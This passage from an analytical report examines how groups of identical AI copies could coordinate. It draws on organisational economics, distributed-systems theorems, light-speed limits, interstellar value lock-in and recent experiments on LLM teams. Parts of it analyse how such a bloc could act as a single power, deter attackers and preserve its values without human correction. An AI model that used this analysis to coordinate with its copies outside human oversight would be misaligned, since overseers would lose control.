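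Copies can do a lot of harm by assuming that they have all seen the same thing. If both warehouse copies assume this, a copy with 10, 20 or 30 batteries will expect the other to have the same number of motors and will send everything. Each copy predicts the other's reasoning perfectly and is wrong only about how many parts the other has. But their average income is $1,556, which is less than they would earn by selling every part separately.

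Guessing those facts soon takes more work than asking. If a colleague may have read any combination of 20 reports, there are more than a million possible contexts to consider, but the colleague could specify which ones it has read in 20 bits. The colleague's decision may also depend on what it thinks the first copy has read, in which case each has to guess at the other's guesses.

A plan agreed in advance avoids much of this guesswork if all the copies can see the event that triggers it. For example, their instructions might say that copy 1 takes over if head office is silent for an hour. If head office has burned down, the others will know whom to follow without communicating. But if only copy 1's line has failed, it observes the same silence. It then starts giving orders while head office is still giving them, and any copies that can hear both have to work out which to obey.

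## What does it cost to turn many reports into one decision?

Even if every report arrives, somebody has to combine them before the group can act as one. The economist Nicholas Kaldor argued in 1934 that this limits a firm's size however many managers it hires, because each decision has to take account of all the others and so must "pass through a single brain". Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, replace the single brain with a staff of any size. They leave out conflicts of interest and assume that sending messages takes no time or effort, so the only remaining obstacle is the time it takes to read and combine information.

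### Adding up a million reports

Their work builds on Radner's *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993), which treats managers as processors of limited capacity. Suppose a head office wants the total of *N* sales figures. Cukrowski (1995) explains in *An Economic Analysis of Numerical Data Processing in the Firm* that each processor keeps a running total and can read and add one figure per step. It can send its total to another processor instantly, but the recipient needs a step to read it.

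In Cukrowski's example, eight processors add up 40 figures. Each starts with five figures, which take five steps. Four processors then pass their totals to the other four, two of those four pass theirs to the other two, and one of those two passes its total to the last. These three rounds take one step each, so the answer is ready after eight steps, whereas a single processor would have needed 40. The processor at the top adds up as many raw figures as each of the others, and it receives reports from subordinates of every rank.

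A flat hierarchy, in which one manager only collects the others' results, is slower because that manager first waits and then has a queue to read. With 1,001 processors and a million figures, it takes 2,000 steps, compared with 1,009 for Radner's arrangement. In general, the shortest possible delay with *P* processors is

*D* = ⌊*N*/*P*⌋ + ⌈log₂(*P* + *N* mod *P*)⌉

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and *N* mod *P* is the remainder when *N* is divided by *P*. For a million figures, this gives:

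| Processors | Delay in steps | Delay if a step takes a minute | Steps of work in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | Almost two years | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,010 | About 17 hours | 1,000,999 |
| 500,000 | 21 | 21 minutes | 1,499,999 |

Adding a million figures takes at least 21 steps, however many processors there are. After the first step, each step can at most double the number of figures a running total covers, and it takes 20 doublings to reach a million. But the delay grows slowly with size, and a billion figures take 31 steps, only ten more.

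The last column measures managerial work by the time managers are busy rather than by the number of managers, as Meagher and Van Zandt (1998) suggested in *Managerial costs for one-shot decentralized information processing*. By this measure, the fastest arrangement takes only 50% more work than the slowest, and the extra work is reading other processors' totals.

A bloc can also make decisions more often by using more processors. If a million new figures arrived every minute, about 1.5 million processors could produce a new total every minute, though each total would still be based on figures that were 21 minutes old.

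Addition is an easy case, because the total of a million figures is hardly longer than one of them and the order of adding does not matter. Choosing the best of many plans is similarly easy, since a processor can compare two plans and pass on the better one. Written reports are harder to combine, and summaries leave things out, so Radner's delays are close to a best case.

Radner's processors also make no mistakes. In *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, Schulte and Grüner (2003) gave each processor a fixed chance of discarding the better of two options. Suppose about half a million copies look for the best of about a million plans, and each comparison is right 99% of the time. The best plan has to win 20 comparisons, so the copies choose it 82% of the time. If one copy instead went through the whole list, comparing each new plan with its current favourite, the best plan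 would have to win half a million comparisons on average, and the copy would choose it about one time in 10,000.

Adding levels to a hierarchy therefore improves decisions in this model, while in Williamson's model of control loss each added level makes them worse. Schulte and Grüner also found that Radner's arrangement chooses the best option more often than two more regular hierarchies, so speed and quality do not conflict. However, they assume that processors make mistakes independently. Copies with the same weights may all undervalue the same kind of plan, and such a plan would then have little chance of being chosen in any arrangement.

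### Deciding on old information

Van Zandt and Radner use a simple example to show that one large decision takes longer than many small ones. Suppose 1,000 firms each choose between two projects. If one administrator in each firm compares its two projects, all the firms can decide in a single step. If the firms merge and want the best 1,000 of all 2,000 projects, comparing projects in pairs takes at least ten steps, however many administrators help.

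This delay matters if the world changes in the meantime. In Van Zandt and Radner's main model, a firm sets its output in every period to match the total demand at *n* sales offices. Their central assumption, an "iron law of delay", is that a decision can use only a limited number of recent reports, however many people work on it. For example, if managers combine reports in pairs, a decision can use at most one report from the last period, two from the last two periods, four from the last three, and so on.

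Suppose a report loses 10% of its value with each step. A single office that acts on its own report after one step gets 90% of the value. If a decision has to combine reports from 1,000 offices, they will be 11 steps old and worth 31% of their original value. With a million offices, they will be worth 11%. The firm could do slightly better by adding its newest reports last, but this would raise the 11% only to about 12%.

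Whether old information limits the size of the firm depends on how the offices' demands are related and how much errors cost. Van Zandt and Radner isolate the effect of delay by comparing their model with one in which firms may have to pay for data but can process it instantly.

In one case, the offices' demands are independent and costs grow with the square of the error. With instant processing, large and small firms do equally well. When processing takes time, a growing firm's average costs approach those of a firm that ignores its data. Firm size then has a limit if old information eventually becomes worthless and processing information is worth the cost for at least one size of firm.

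In another case, every office's demand follows the same trend, apart from random noise, and what matters is the error per office. Delay then doesn't limit the firm's size, because a large firm can use the same few recent reports as a small one and scale up the answer. A bloc estimating how fast an epidemic was spreading could combine 1,000 random reports in 11 steps, whether it had ten thousand members or ten billion.

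Most real problems have both common and local causes. Larger firms still have an advantage on these problems when processing is instant. But Van Zandt and Radner construct an example in which delay reverses that advantage, and the best firm has only one office.

Dai would reply that a large firm can leave its divisions alone. Van Zandt and Radner answer that copying the organisation of several small firms would "literally turn the large firm into several smaller firms". They define a firm by whether its parts decide together, not by who owns it. Two farmers who buy a big tractor and farm their land together form one enterprise, even if each keeps his own land. By this definition, a bloc whose members decide separately is several actors.

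### How much can the centre leave to others?

Van Zandt and Radner consider only offices that either make one joint decision or do not coordinate at all. Van Zandt (1994), in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, studies an intermediate case. A central office divides a resource, such as steel, among divisions, and each division divides its share among workshops.

With 1,024 workshops and no divisions, the central office needs 14 periods to collect the data and divide the steel. With 32 divisions of 32 workshops, each division needs only nine periods, so the workshops' shares are based on more recent information. But the central office has to wait for the divisions, so its own information is 18 periods old. Total work rises by only about 4%.

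The preliminary paper *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation* (Van Zandt, 2002) models an organisation that can add any number of levels. If managers cost nothing, its size has no limit, because a new head office above several existing organisations does not slow them down and can make a few useful transfers of resources between them even with very old information. If managers cost anything, there is a limit, because the value of these transfers keeps falling as the organisation grows, while the cost of working them out does not.

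For example, suppose that coordinating a division is worth $100 a day with fresh information, that this value falls by 10% with each step of delay, and that the head office spends $5 a day on each division. Coordination is worth the cost if the information is at most 28 steps old. In Radner's model, that is long enough to combine reports from about 134 million workshops. (This ignores the fixed delay that Van Zandt adds at each level.) The limit changes enormously with the assumptions:

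| Change | Longest useful delay | Most workshops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 steps | 134 million |
| The head office costs half as much | 35 steps | 17 billion |
| The world changes twice as fast | 14 steps | 8,192 |
| Processors work twice as fast | 56 shorter steps | 36 million billion |

Copies that read much faster than people could therefore support far larger organisations, as long as the world does not speed up too. Van Zandt notes that better information technology speeds up both a firm's own processing and its rivals' reactions. If the copies' reading speed and the world's rate of change both doubled, the limit in this example would stay at 134 million. A bloc of fast copies would have a great advantage in managing forests or shipping, which would not change faster because the copies did, but a much smaller one in a market or a war against other copies.

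There is little evidence from human firms. Van Zandt and Radner cite a 1994 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that linked information technology to smaller firms. The effect of a faster-changing world may have outweighed that of faster processing, but the finding would also fit Coase's point that better communication makes markets cheaper to use.

Van Zandt's limit also depends on the assumption that conditions at different workshops change independently. Most of these changes cancel out inside a large division, so moving steel between two divisions of a million workshops each is worth no more than moving it between two single workshops, and a head office soon costs more than it earns. If an invasion or a drought hit a whole division at once, the value of a decision at the top would grow with the size of the division, and even a late decision could be worth a great deal.

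### Which problems should go to the top?

In the models so far, every processor takes the same time to read every message. *The Firm as a Communication Network* (Bolton and Dewatripont, 1994) assumes that people absorb information faster if they specialise in one kind. Suppose a familiar report takes one minute to read and an unfamiliar one takes three. Two generalists who split 60 legal and 60 engineering reports at random would each need three hours. Two specialists would each need one hour, so specialising is worthwhile if telling each other what they found takes less than the two hours each of them saves.

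Bolton and Dewatripont conclude that efficient networks are centralised and that people delegate tasks to subordinates only when overloaded. An earlier version of *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1992) stresses that a firm can save a lot of communication by restricting who may contact whom. Both points could apply to copies. They have the same training, but a copy that already has a contract in its context can understand an amendment faster than one that must read the contract first. A bloc can also start more copies from that context whenever it needs more specialists.

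In 2000, Luis Garicano proposed another reason for hierarchies. In his model, production workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rare ones up to specialists. Suppose 1,000 workers each meet 20 problems a day, one of them rare, and a specialist can solve 50 rare ones a day. The firm needs 20 specialists, and only they have to learn about the rare problems. In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg survey later work that uses this idea to explain wage inequality, firm growth and offshoring, and report that the early evidence supports it.

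Much of this reasoning fails when the copies at the top and bottom of the hierarchy are equally able. Training a model to solve rare problems costs the same whether 20 copies or 1,000 use it. If one copy finds a problem too hard, passing it to another doesn't help, because a copy with the same weights is no more skilled. The first copy can instead work on the problem for longer, or look up the notes a specialist copy would have used. Garicano's hierarchy would make sense again if a bloc used small, cheap models for routine work and a large model for the rest, but its members would then no longer be identical.

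Copies would still need to refer problems to the head office when solving them requires facts from several parts of the bloc, as in Jensen and Meckling's example of designing a new product. Any copy could decide once it had those facts, so the head office could assign each question to a different copy instead of overworking one. But if the answers depended on one another, somebody would still have to combine them, which would bring back Kaldor's problem and Radner's delay.

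### Why should copies not simply vote?

Voting takes little communication, since each member sends only a yes or a no, but majority votes on connected questions can contradict each other. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed this problem, known as the discursive dilemma, in 2002. Suppose three copies run a chemical plant and agree that they should shut down a reactor if both its pressure sensor works and a reading as high as the current one is dangerous.

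| | Does the sensor work? | Is such a reading dangerous? | Shut down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy B | Yes | No | No |
| Copy C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each copy's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not, because the majority accepts both reasons for shutting down the reactor and still votes to keep it running. List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can always turn consistent individual judgments into consistent and complete group judgments if it accepts every consistent set of judgments, counts all members equally, and treats all the questions alike.

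The copies could vote only on the two reasons and derive the decision from the results, which would shut down the reactor. Or they could vote only on the decision, which would keep it running. Both methods avoid the contradiction, but neither uses the evidence behind the copies' opinions. Copy C may distrust the sensor because it has read an old fault report, and copy A may know that an engineer replaced the sensor last week. If A tells C this, C will probably change its mind, and a majority will then favor shutting down the reactor under either method.

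A vote also leaves out how strong each member's evidence is. Suppose three copies each start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a pipe is leaking. Copy A sees a reading that is 20 times as likely if there is a leak, so it raises its estimate to 95%. Copies B and C each see a reading that is twice as likely if there is no leak, so they lower theirs to 33% and outvote A. But if the three readings are independent, the combined odds are 20 to 4 in favour of a leak, which is an 83% chance.

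Reporting probabilities would help, but the copies would still need the source of each one. If B and C had both read the same gauge, its evidence should count only once, and the combined odds would be 20 to 2, or 91%. A copy that received only the three percentages could not determine whether B and C had used the same gauge.

People have a good reason to vote anyway, because their interests differ. A manager whose bonus depends on the plant could hide the fault report or exaggerate the cost of a shutdown, and voting limits that manager's influence on the decision to one vote. Copies with shared values don't need this protection, so they lose less by pooling their evidence and letting one copy draw the conclusion.

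Votes can still be useful when evidence is hard to send. If 1,001 copies each have separate evidence, are each right 60% of the time, and make independent errors, a majority vote will be wrong less than once in a billion times. But if the copies have all read the same misleading report, or share a false belief from training, a thousand votes may be no more accurate than one.

### Agreeing without sharing the evidence

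Copies that discuss a question can usually agree without sharing everything they know. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two perfectly rational agents start with the same beliefs, and their current estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal, even if they rest on different evidence. His theorem left open how long the agents would have to talk before their estimates became common knowledge.

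The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two such agents need to exchange only on the order of 1/ε² bits to agree on a probability to within ε, with high probability. Agreement to within ten percentage points takes on the order of 100 bits, and to within one point, on the order of 10,000. These numbers don't depend on how much each agent has read.

The conversation can be short because the agents soon stop surprising each other by much. Whenever one agent announces an estimate far from what the other expected, the other learns something and changes its own estimate. But a probability has to stay between zero and one, and a rational agent's estimate cannot keep swinging widely as it learns more. Aaronson extended the result to three or more agents.

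Copies probably fit the assumption of shared starting beliefs better than people do, because they have the same training. But they are not perfectly rational, and working out what another agent's estimate implies can be much harder than reading it. Aaronson also gave a procedure that lets agents with limited computing power imitate perfectly rational ones. It still needs few messages, but its running time grows exponentially with 1/ε⁶. For agreement to within ten percentage points, 1/ε⁶ is a million, so no computer could finish the calculation in the worst case.

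Copies can also agree without having used all their evidence. Suppose one copy knows which of two plugs a factory makes, and another knows which of two sockets a second factory makes. Each plug fits only one of the sockets, and all combinations are equally likely. If both copies are asked whether the parts will fit, each says 50%. They agree at once and have no reason to continue, although one of them could settle the question by naming its part. The same can happen in a bloc of any size, so a head office that stops asking questions once its copies agree may miss an answer they already have between them.

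## How far apart can copies be and still decide together?

Radner's processors send their totals instantly, but no real message can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second in empty space and about 200,000 in an optical fibre. When half a million processors add up a million figures, 19 messages have to follow one after another. If copies did this job at a minute per step, it would take 21 minutes, and sending each of those messages to the far side of the Earth would add only two seconds in total.

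Much faster copies would notice the delay, because they could do so much while they waited. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's example of an emulated brain that runs a million times as fast as a biological one and completes a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. The table gives the shortest possible round-trip times for a message and how long each would seem to a fast mind. The first three are through fibre and the others through space.

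| Where the other copy is | Round trip | At 1,000 times human speed | At a million times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 metres away in a data centre | 2 microseconds | 2 milliseconds | 2 seconds |
| Across the Atlantic (6,000 km) | 60 milliseconds | 1 minute | 17 hours |
| The far side of the Earth (20,000 km) | 200 milliseconds | 3 minutes | 2.3 days |
| The Moon | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes | 30 days |
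| Mars | 6 to 45 minutes | 4 to 31 days | 12 to 85 years |
| The nearest star | 8.5 years | 8,500 years | 8.5 million years |

Real networks are slower, because cables take detours and equipment adds delay. Even so, a copy that writes 100 tokens a second loses only about 20 tokens while it waits for an answer from the far side of the Earth. If it ran a thousand times as fast, it would lose about 20,000.

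### How wide can a group be?

Suppose something happens at one end of a group, and the copy there needs to know what a copy at the other end thinks. If they are a distance *d* apart, the question takes *d*/*c* to arrive, where *c* is the speed of light, and the answer takes just as long to return. If the decision is due within a time *t*, then 2*d*/*c* can be at most *t*, so

*d* ≤ *ct*/2.

A head office in the middle does not relax this limit. News from the edge, the head office's questions, the copies' answers and the final orders each travel half the width of the group, which again adds up to two full widths. The group can be twice as wide if it makes decisions at a scheduled time. If all the copies send out what they know at noon, each has heard from all the others after a single crossing.

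Time spent thinking also counts against the deadline. If the copies take time *w* to read the messages and decide, the greatest width is *c*(*t* − *w*)/2. A group that runs a power grid over fibre and has to respond to faults within ten milliseconds could span 1,000 kilometres if thinking took no time, which is enough for Germany but not for Europe. If thinking takes four milliseconds, the limit falls to 600 kilometres. A group that has a day to decide could span about 13 billion kilometres, which is wider than the orbit of Neptune.

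### What does agreement cost?

A group that waits for every member to answer will get stuck as soon as one breaks down, so groups of computers normally act once more than half their members have answered. This is safe because any two majorities have at least one member in common. If three copies out of five have approved spending the last of a budget, any other three will include at least one that knows about it. Half would not be enough, since two separate sets of three in a group of six could approve different plans.

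Only a few members need to vote. A bloc of a million copies could let five of them keep the official record of its decisions, and if three of the five were in the same city, they could agree in under a millisecond. A copy on the Moon would wait at least 2.6 seconds for their decision on anything it reported. An earthquake in that city could stop the whole bloc from deciding. Putting the five on different continents would remove this danger, but every decision would then have to wait for messages between continents.

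When a network failure stops all messages between two parts of a group, called a *partition*, the group cannot guarantee both consistency and availability. A system is *consistent* if its answers are those a single computer would give if it handled all requests one at a time. It is *available* if every working part eventually answers every request. Gilbert and Lynch (2002) proved this result, known as the CAP theorem, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*.

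Suppose copies on Earth and Mars share a reserve of 100 tonnes of fuel, and the link between them fails. A copy on Earth gives all the fuel to a ship. Somebody then asks a copy on Mars how much is left. The Martian copy can't detect the withdrawal, so it must either answer 100 tonnes, which is wrong, or refuse to answer until the link returns. Having the same goals as the copy on Earth doesn't help, because the Martian copy can't infer from those goals that the fuel is gone.

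Clocks help a little if copies know the longest time a message can take, because they can wait that long for a reply and then answer from their own latest records. Gilbert and Lynch show that these answers are wrong only if messages have actually been lost. But if Earth keeps the record of the fuel, a copy on Mars may have to wait up to 45 minutes to answer. If it has to decide sooner, it must do so without Earth's reply, just as if the link had failed.

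Agreement can also fail when every message arrives. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) considered a group in which each member starts with a 0 or a 1 and all must settle on the same value. Messages can take any length of time, the members share no clock, and one member may stop working without warning. They proved that no deterministic method (one that makes no random choices) can guarantee that the group will ever decide.

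The proof relies on the fact that nobody can tell a dead member from a slow one. Some sets of starting values must lead to the result 0 and others to 1. If we change a set of the first kind into one of the second, one value at a time, at some point changing a single member's value must switch the result. Now suppose that this member never sends anything. The others cannot tell whether they started from the set just before the switch or the one just after it, so they will reach the same result in both cases. At least one of these two sets could therefore have led to either result, depending on whether that member was silent.

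The group can also stay undecided forever. Fischer and colleagues showed that messages can always arrive in an order that delivers whichever message is due next and still leaves both results possible.

The result from Fischer and colleagues still allows agreement in practice. A designer can assume some limit on delays, or accept a method that finishes with probability 1 instead of with certainty. A group can even agree without any limit on delays if more than half of its members are working at the start and none fails during the process. The time light takes to reach Mars is predictable, so distance does not cause the problem, but it does make it slower to find out who has failed. A copy on Earth may have to wait 45 minutes before it can conclude anything from a lack of reply from Mars, and 8.5 years for the nearest star.

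### Which work needs no waiting?

Copies can do some kinds of work without waiting for one another at all. Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, explain a theorem that separates these from the rest. It uses "coordination" in a narrow sense that leaves out the ordinary exchange of data and covers only messages that a group would need even if all its data were in one place, such as confirmation that nothing more is coming. A program can give consistent results without such messages if and only if it is monotonic, which means that new information can add to its results but never overturn them. In symbols, if the information *S* is part of the information *T*, then

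*P*(*S*) ⊆ *P*(*T*).

CALM is short for "consistency as logical monotonicity".

Deadlock detection and garbage collection, two routine jobs in large computer systems, illustrate the difference. In a deadlock, one task waits for something a second task holds, while the second waits for something the first holds. Any machine that finds such a circle can report it at once, because no information from other machines will make the circle disappear. Garbage collection means deleting data that no program can reach any more. A machine that has found no path to an item can't safely delete it until it has checked with all the other machines, because one of them may have a path to it.

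A bloc would face the same difference whenever it searched for something. If a million copies are testing drugs, the first copy to find one that works can announce it immediately, but no copy can announce that none of the drugs works until every copy has reported, including the slowest and the furthest away.

Designers can sometimes rearrange a job so that it needs less waiting. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe an Amazon shopping basket that many servers track at once. If each server keeps one growing list of additions and another of deletions, the servers can handle deletions without coordinating. They all end up with the same basket whatever order the requests arrive in, even if a deletion reaches a server before the item has been added.

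Checking out was harder because a late addition might still be on its way. In later work, the customer's browser sent a list of all its earlier requests along with the checkout, so each server could tell when it had received everything. Some of the best data stores spent 90% of their time waiting for coordination, and one designed to avoid it ran more than a hundred times as fast.

Hellerstein (2026), in *Complete CALM*, extends the theorem to jobs with several acceptable results and works out which decisions need coordination. They are the ones that permanently rule out a possibility, and he calls them commitments. Suppose three people vote between Ann and Bob. If the first two votes are for Ann, officials can declare her the winner without waiting for the third. If the first two votes are split, officials can announce that nobody has won yet, because the final result will only add to that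 announcement. Closing the polls at that point would be a commitment, because it would rule out a win for either candidate.

Hellerstein also proves that a partition forces a choice between consistency and availability only for jobs that are not monotonic in this wider sense. A bloc spread across the solar system could therefore pool its discoveries without any copy waiting for confirmation. It would still need a round trip of messages to spend the last of a shared budget or sign an exclusive contract. The discoveries could also be hours old when they arrived, since the theorem guarantees that copies end up with the same results but not that the results are recent.

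### Would fast minds crowd together?

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes a future society of "ems", emulations of human brains that typically run at a thousand times human speed. Ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality if signals between them take less time than an em needs to react, and Hanson puts the limit at this speed at 15 kilometres. This fits the *ct*/2 rule if an em's reaction time feels like a tenth of a second, which is a ten-thousandth of a second in ordinary time.

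Most ems therefore live in a few large and very dense cities, where cooling pipes fill about half the space. The city centres attract faster ems and those whose tasks are closely connected, although the very fastest often live at the edges. Speeds fall into classes, each about eight times as fast as the one below, and different districts may suit different classes. Space travel has little appeal, because a six-month voyage to Mars would feel like 500 years to an em running at a thousand times human speed.

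Keith Henson, an early campaigner for settling space, had reached a more extreme conclusion in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* (2012). He imagined minds that ran a million times as fast as ours and would tolerate a delay of two subjective seconds in conversation, so they could be at most 300 metres apart. About 28 million would fit in a single layer on a sphere 300 metres across if each took up a cube ten centimetres wide. The sphere would be in the deep ocean to keep them cool. Henson expected humanity to break up into many such communities, and noted that the Roman Empire had broken up partly because its communications failed.

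In Henson's design, making the minds ten times as fast reduces the largest community by a factor of 100, because the sphere is only a tenth as wide. The larger, slower community would therefore do ten times as much thinking in total. A bloc that mostly cared about total thinking would have a reason to run its copies more slowly and spread them out, unless it had to react quickly to rivals.

Hanson, who quoted Henson's figures in *Henson On Ems*, doubted that competition would push minds to such speeds, since running a million times as fast should cost about a million times as much. He also doubted that easy conversation determines the size of a culture, because people had integrated cultures when messages took weeks and still have many separate ones now that they can talk almost instantly. He expected ems to form some kind of unit at the scale of easy conversation, but also to have important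 dealings over longer distances.

Both the 15 kilometres and the 300 metres are limits on comfort. Ems on opposite sides of the Earth could still settle a question in a second of ordinary time, though at a thousand times human speed it would feel like 17 minutes. That would be too slow only for decisions needed in less than a second. Most matters that people deal with today are not that urgent, so the speed of light hardly limits a bloc that stays on one planet. The delay would matter more if the bloc's opponents were equally fast.

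### Can copies stay united across the stars?

Copies at different stars would have to wait years for an answer from each other. *Against the Empire* (2008) considers a model of advanced civilisations as compact "city-states" that stop growing when delay, limited bandwidth and noise would make a larger one less efficient. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) argues that a civilisation spread between stars could not keep a single culture. A culture depends on collective action and sometimes on coercion, and both become impossible when messages take longer to arrive than cultures take to change. A ruler could not control colonies further away than light travels in a lifetime.

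Over the longest distances, the number of messages is limited too, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies apart. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2022) calculates how many signals a new colony and its home galaxy could ever send back and forth. The total is about 2,770 for the nearest large galaxy not gravitationally bound to our own group, and about 70 for the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away. If a civilisation expanded at close to the speed of light, seven eighths of the volume it finally occupied would be too far away to send even one signal home.

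Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that AGI could nevertheless preserve a detailed specification of almost any values without error, and that institutions built on AGI could competently pursue those values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. Digital error correction would repair small faults in the stored values, and copies kept in several places would protect against large ones.

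As a rough calculation, suppose a colony stores the values in a file of ten trillion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks. A single file would have about ten million errors by the first check. If the colony keeps seven copies of the file and resets each bit to match the majority, the chance of any error remaining is less than one in two billion. After a million checks, it is about one in 3,000. This assumes that faults are independent, so the method doesn't protect against someone who deliberately changes all seven copies. Each colony can keep its own copies, so it can correct errors without any contact with home.

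This removes the main reason the *Ĝ* paper gives for expecting a civilisation to split up. Human colonies drift apart because each generation learns its values from the people around it, and a distant ruler cannot correct the changes. A colony of copies could restart the original version at any time and ask it whether its successors were still following the policy. But the colonies' knowledge would still diverge, so two colonies with the same values could reach opposite conclusions from different evidence. They might also interpret the stored values differently in a situation those values did not clearly cover.

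Colonies like these would share a policy, but they could not make a new decision together in time to act on it. This is loose coordination, in which members follow a policy agreed in advance and rarely communicate. Tight coordination, in which members continually exchange information and adjust to one another, is still subject to the *ct*/2 limit.

Loose coordination can be enough to deter an attack. If an outsider knows that every colony will eventually retaliate for an attack on any of them, it has a reason to treat them as one power, even though news of the attack would take years to reach the others. Bargaining is harder. A colony at the nearest star would have to wait 8.5 years for Earth's consent to a treaty, and in the meantime Earth might have promised the same territory to someone else. The colonies could avoid such contradictions if each promised only what it controlled, but an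 outsider would then be making a deal with one colony rather than the whole bloc.

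## What have controlled experiments with teams of one model found?

Distance causes almost no delay between copies in one data centre, but the copies still have to divide up their work, pass on what they know and combine the results. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how well they do this by giving the same tasks to single AI agents and to teams of copies of one model. Computer engineers faced a similar problem when they first linked many processors, and two of their laws help to explain the results.

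### How much faster can a larger team be?

Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that some parts of a job have to happen one after another, so extra processors cannot speed them up. If *p* is the share of the work that processors can do at the same time, *N* processors finish the job

*S*(*N*) = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

times as fast as one. If half of the work has to happen in sequence, no number of processors can more than double the speed. If only 5% does, the limit is 20 times.

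Amdahl's law assumes that the processors never have to consult each other. Neil Gunther's Universal Scalability Law adds a cost for this:

*S*(*N*) = *N* / (1 + *s*(*N* − 1) + *kN*(*N* − 1))

Here *s* is the share of the work that has to happen in sequence, and *k* is the cost of keeping two members consistent, for instance when one of them changes a file that the other is using. If *k* is zero, this is Amdahl's law in another form. If *k* is above zero, the last term grows with the square of the team's size, so the speed-up reaches a peak at

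*N* = √((1 − *s*)/*k*)

and then falls. For example, if *s* is 5% and *k* is 0.001, the best team has 31 members and works nine times as fast as one. A team of 100 works only 6.3 times as fast, and a team of 1,000 is slower than a single member. Reducing *k* to a hundredth of that value raises the best size only tenfold, to 308.

Both laws describe a job of fixed size. John Gustafson proposed a different law in 1988 for jobs that grow with the number of processors. As with Becker and Murphy's teams, a peak in Gunther's formula limits how many copies can usefully work on one job, but not how many can belong to the bloc.

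### What happens when copies divide up a coding job?

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compared Amdahl's law with the performance of teams of one to five copies of the same model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team had to write twenty short functions, for example for a mathematics library. In the most parallel version of the task, eighteen functions were independent of one another. In a mixed version, ten formed a chain in which each function needed the one before it, and in the most sequential version, sixteen formed such a chain. Amdahl's law limits the speed-up from five copies to a factor of 3.6 in the first version, 1.7 in the second and 1.2 in the third.

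In one experiment, a program assigned every function to a copy before work began. Across all tasks and models, the median speed-up was 1.36. Teams gained most on the most parallel tasks, as Amdahl's law predicts, but on those tasks GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell clearly short of the law's limit. In the other experiment, the copies discussed who would do what, and the median speed-up was 0.88, which means these teams typically took about 14% longer than one copy working alone.

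The self-organised teams also failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for the teams with assigned tasks. Copies edited the same file at the same time, replaced functions that a teammate had already written, and started functions whose prerequisites did not exist yet. In one run, all three copies of Gemini claimed the first function in the first round. One planned to round numbers to two decimal places and another to three. Their identical claims are an example of the symmetry problem that Angluin, and Itai and Rodeh, studied in processors. Assigning the work in advance solves it in the same way as numbering the copies.

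Larger self-organised teams used more tokens without working any faster. Even when tasks were assigned, teams working on the most sequential jobs used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single copy, on average, and were only 1.13 times as fast. Some of the extra tokens came from messages sent by idle copies. In one run with Gemini 3 Flash, 45% of the replies achieved nothing, including several that congratulated a teammate on finishing a function. Better software could switch idle copies off, so this part of the extra token use is not a basic limit on teamwork.

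One advantage of letting copies choose their own tasks was that a fast copy could pick up work that a slow one had not reached. As a result, the slowest copy in a typical round finished 1.4 seconds after the average one, compared with 2.6 seconds in teams with assigned tasks.

The figure of 0.88 probably makes the self-organised teams look better than they were. Mieczkowski and colleagues reran any runs that did not finish within a set number of rounds, and excluded those that still failed. All 91 reruns were of self-organised teams. On the other hand, a single copy could finish the whole job fairly quickly, so a few rounds of discussion used up much of the time a team could have saved.

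### Can copies put together what each of them knows?

Everyone in these coding teams could see the same files. In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a problem closer to Hayek's, in which each member starts with different information. They divided the data for 30 computing tasks equally among 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 copies and let the copies decide what to tell each other. Every copy then had to give the answer for the whole data set. Larger teams received more data, so each copy's share stayed the same size.

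The tasks differed in how much information the copies had to exchange. In combining tasks, such as finding the largest number, each copy could work out a partial result and send it to a copy that collected them. In neighbour tasks, such as calculating a running total, a copy mainly needed results from the copies next to it. In reshuffling tasks, such as sorting one long list, any copy might need data from any other. The table shows how often copies of DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models, gave the correct answer.

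| Type of task | 2 copies | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining | 85% | 72% | 69% | 66% | 38% | 41% |
| Neighbour | 62% | 55% | 28% | 30% | 17% | 14% |
| Reshuffling | 36% | 17% | 10% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Over all tasks and sizes, DeepSeek's success rate was 37%, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 8% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next.

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to failures of coordination, but part of it arose because larger problems were much harder even without any coordination. When they gave all the data to a single copy of GPT-OSS-120B, it succeeded on combining tasks 97% of the time with enough data for a team of two, but only 20% of the time with enough for a team of 100. The corresponding teams succeeded 82% and 10% of the time. Still, the single copy did better than the team at every size and on every type of task. On reshuffling tasks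 with the most data, it succeeded 10% of the time, while the team never did. A bloc would need a team mainly when no single copy could read all the data, and Liu and colleagues did not compare a single copy with a team in that situation.

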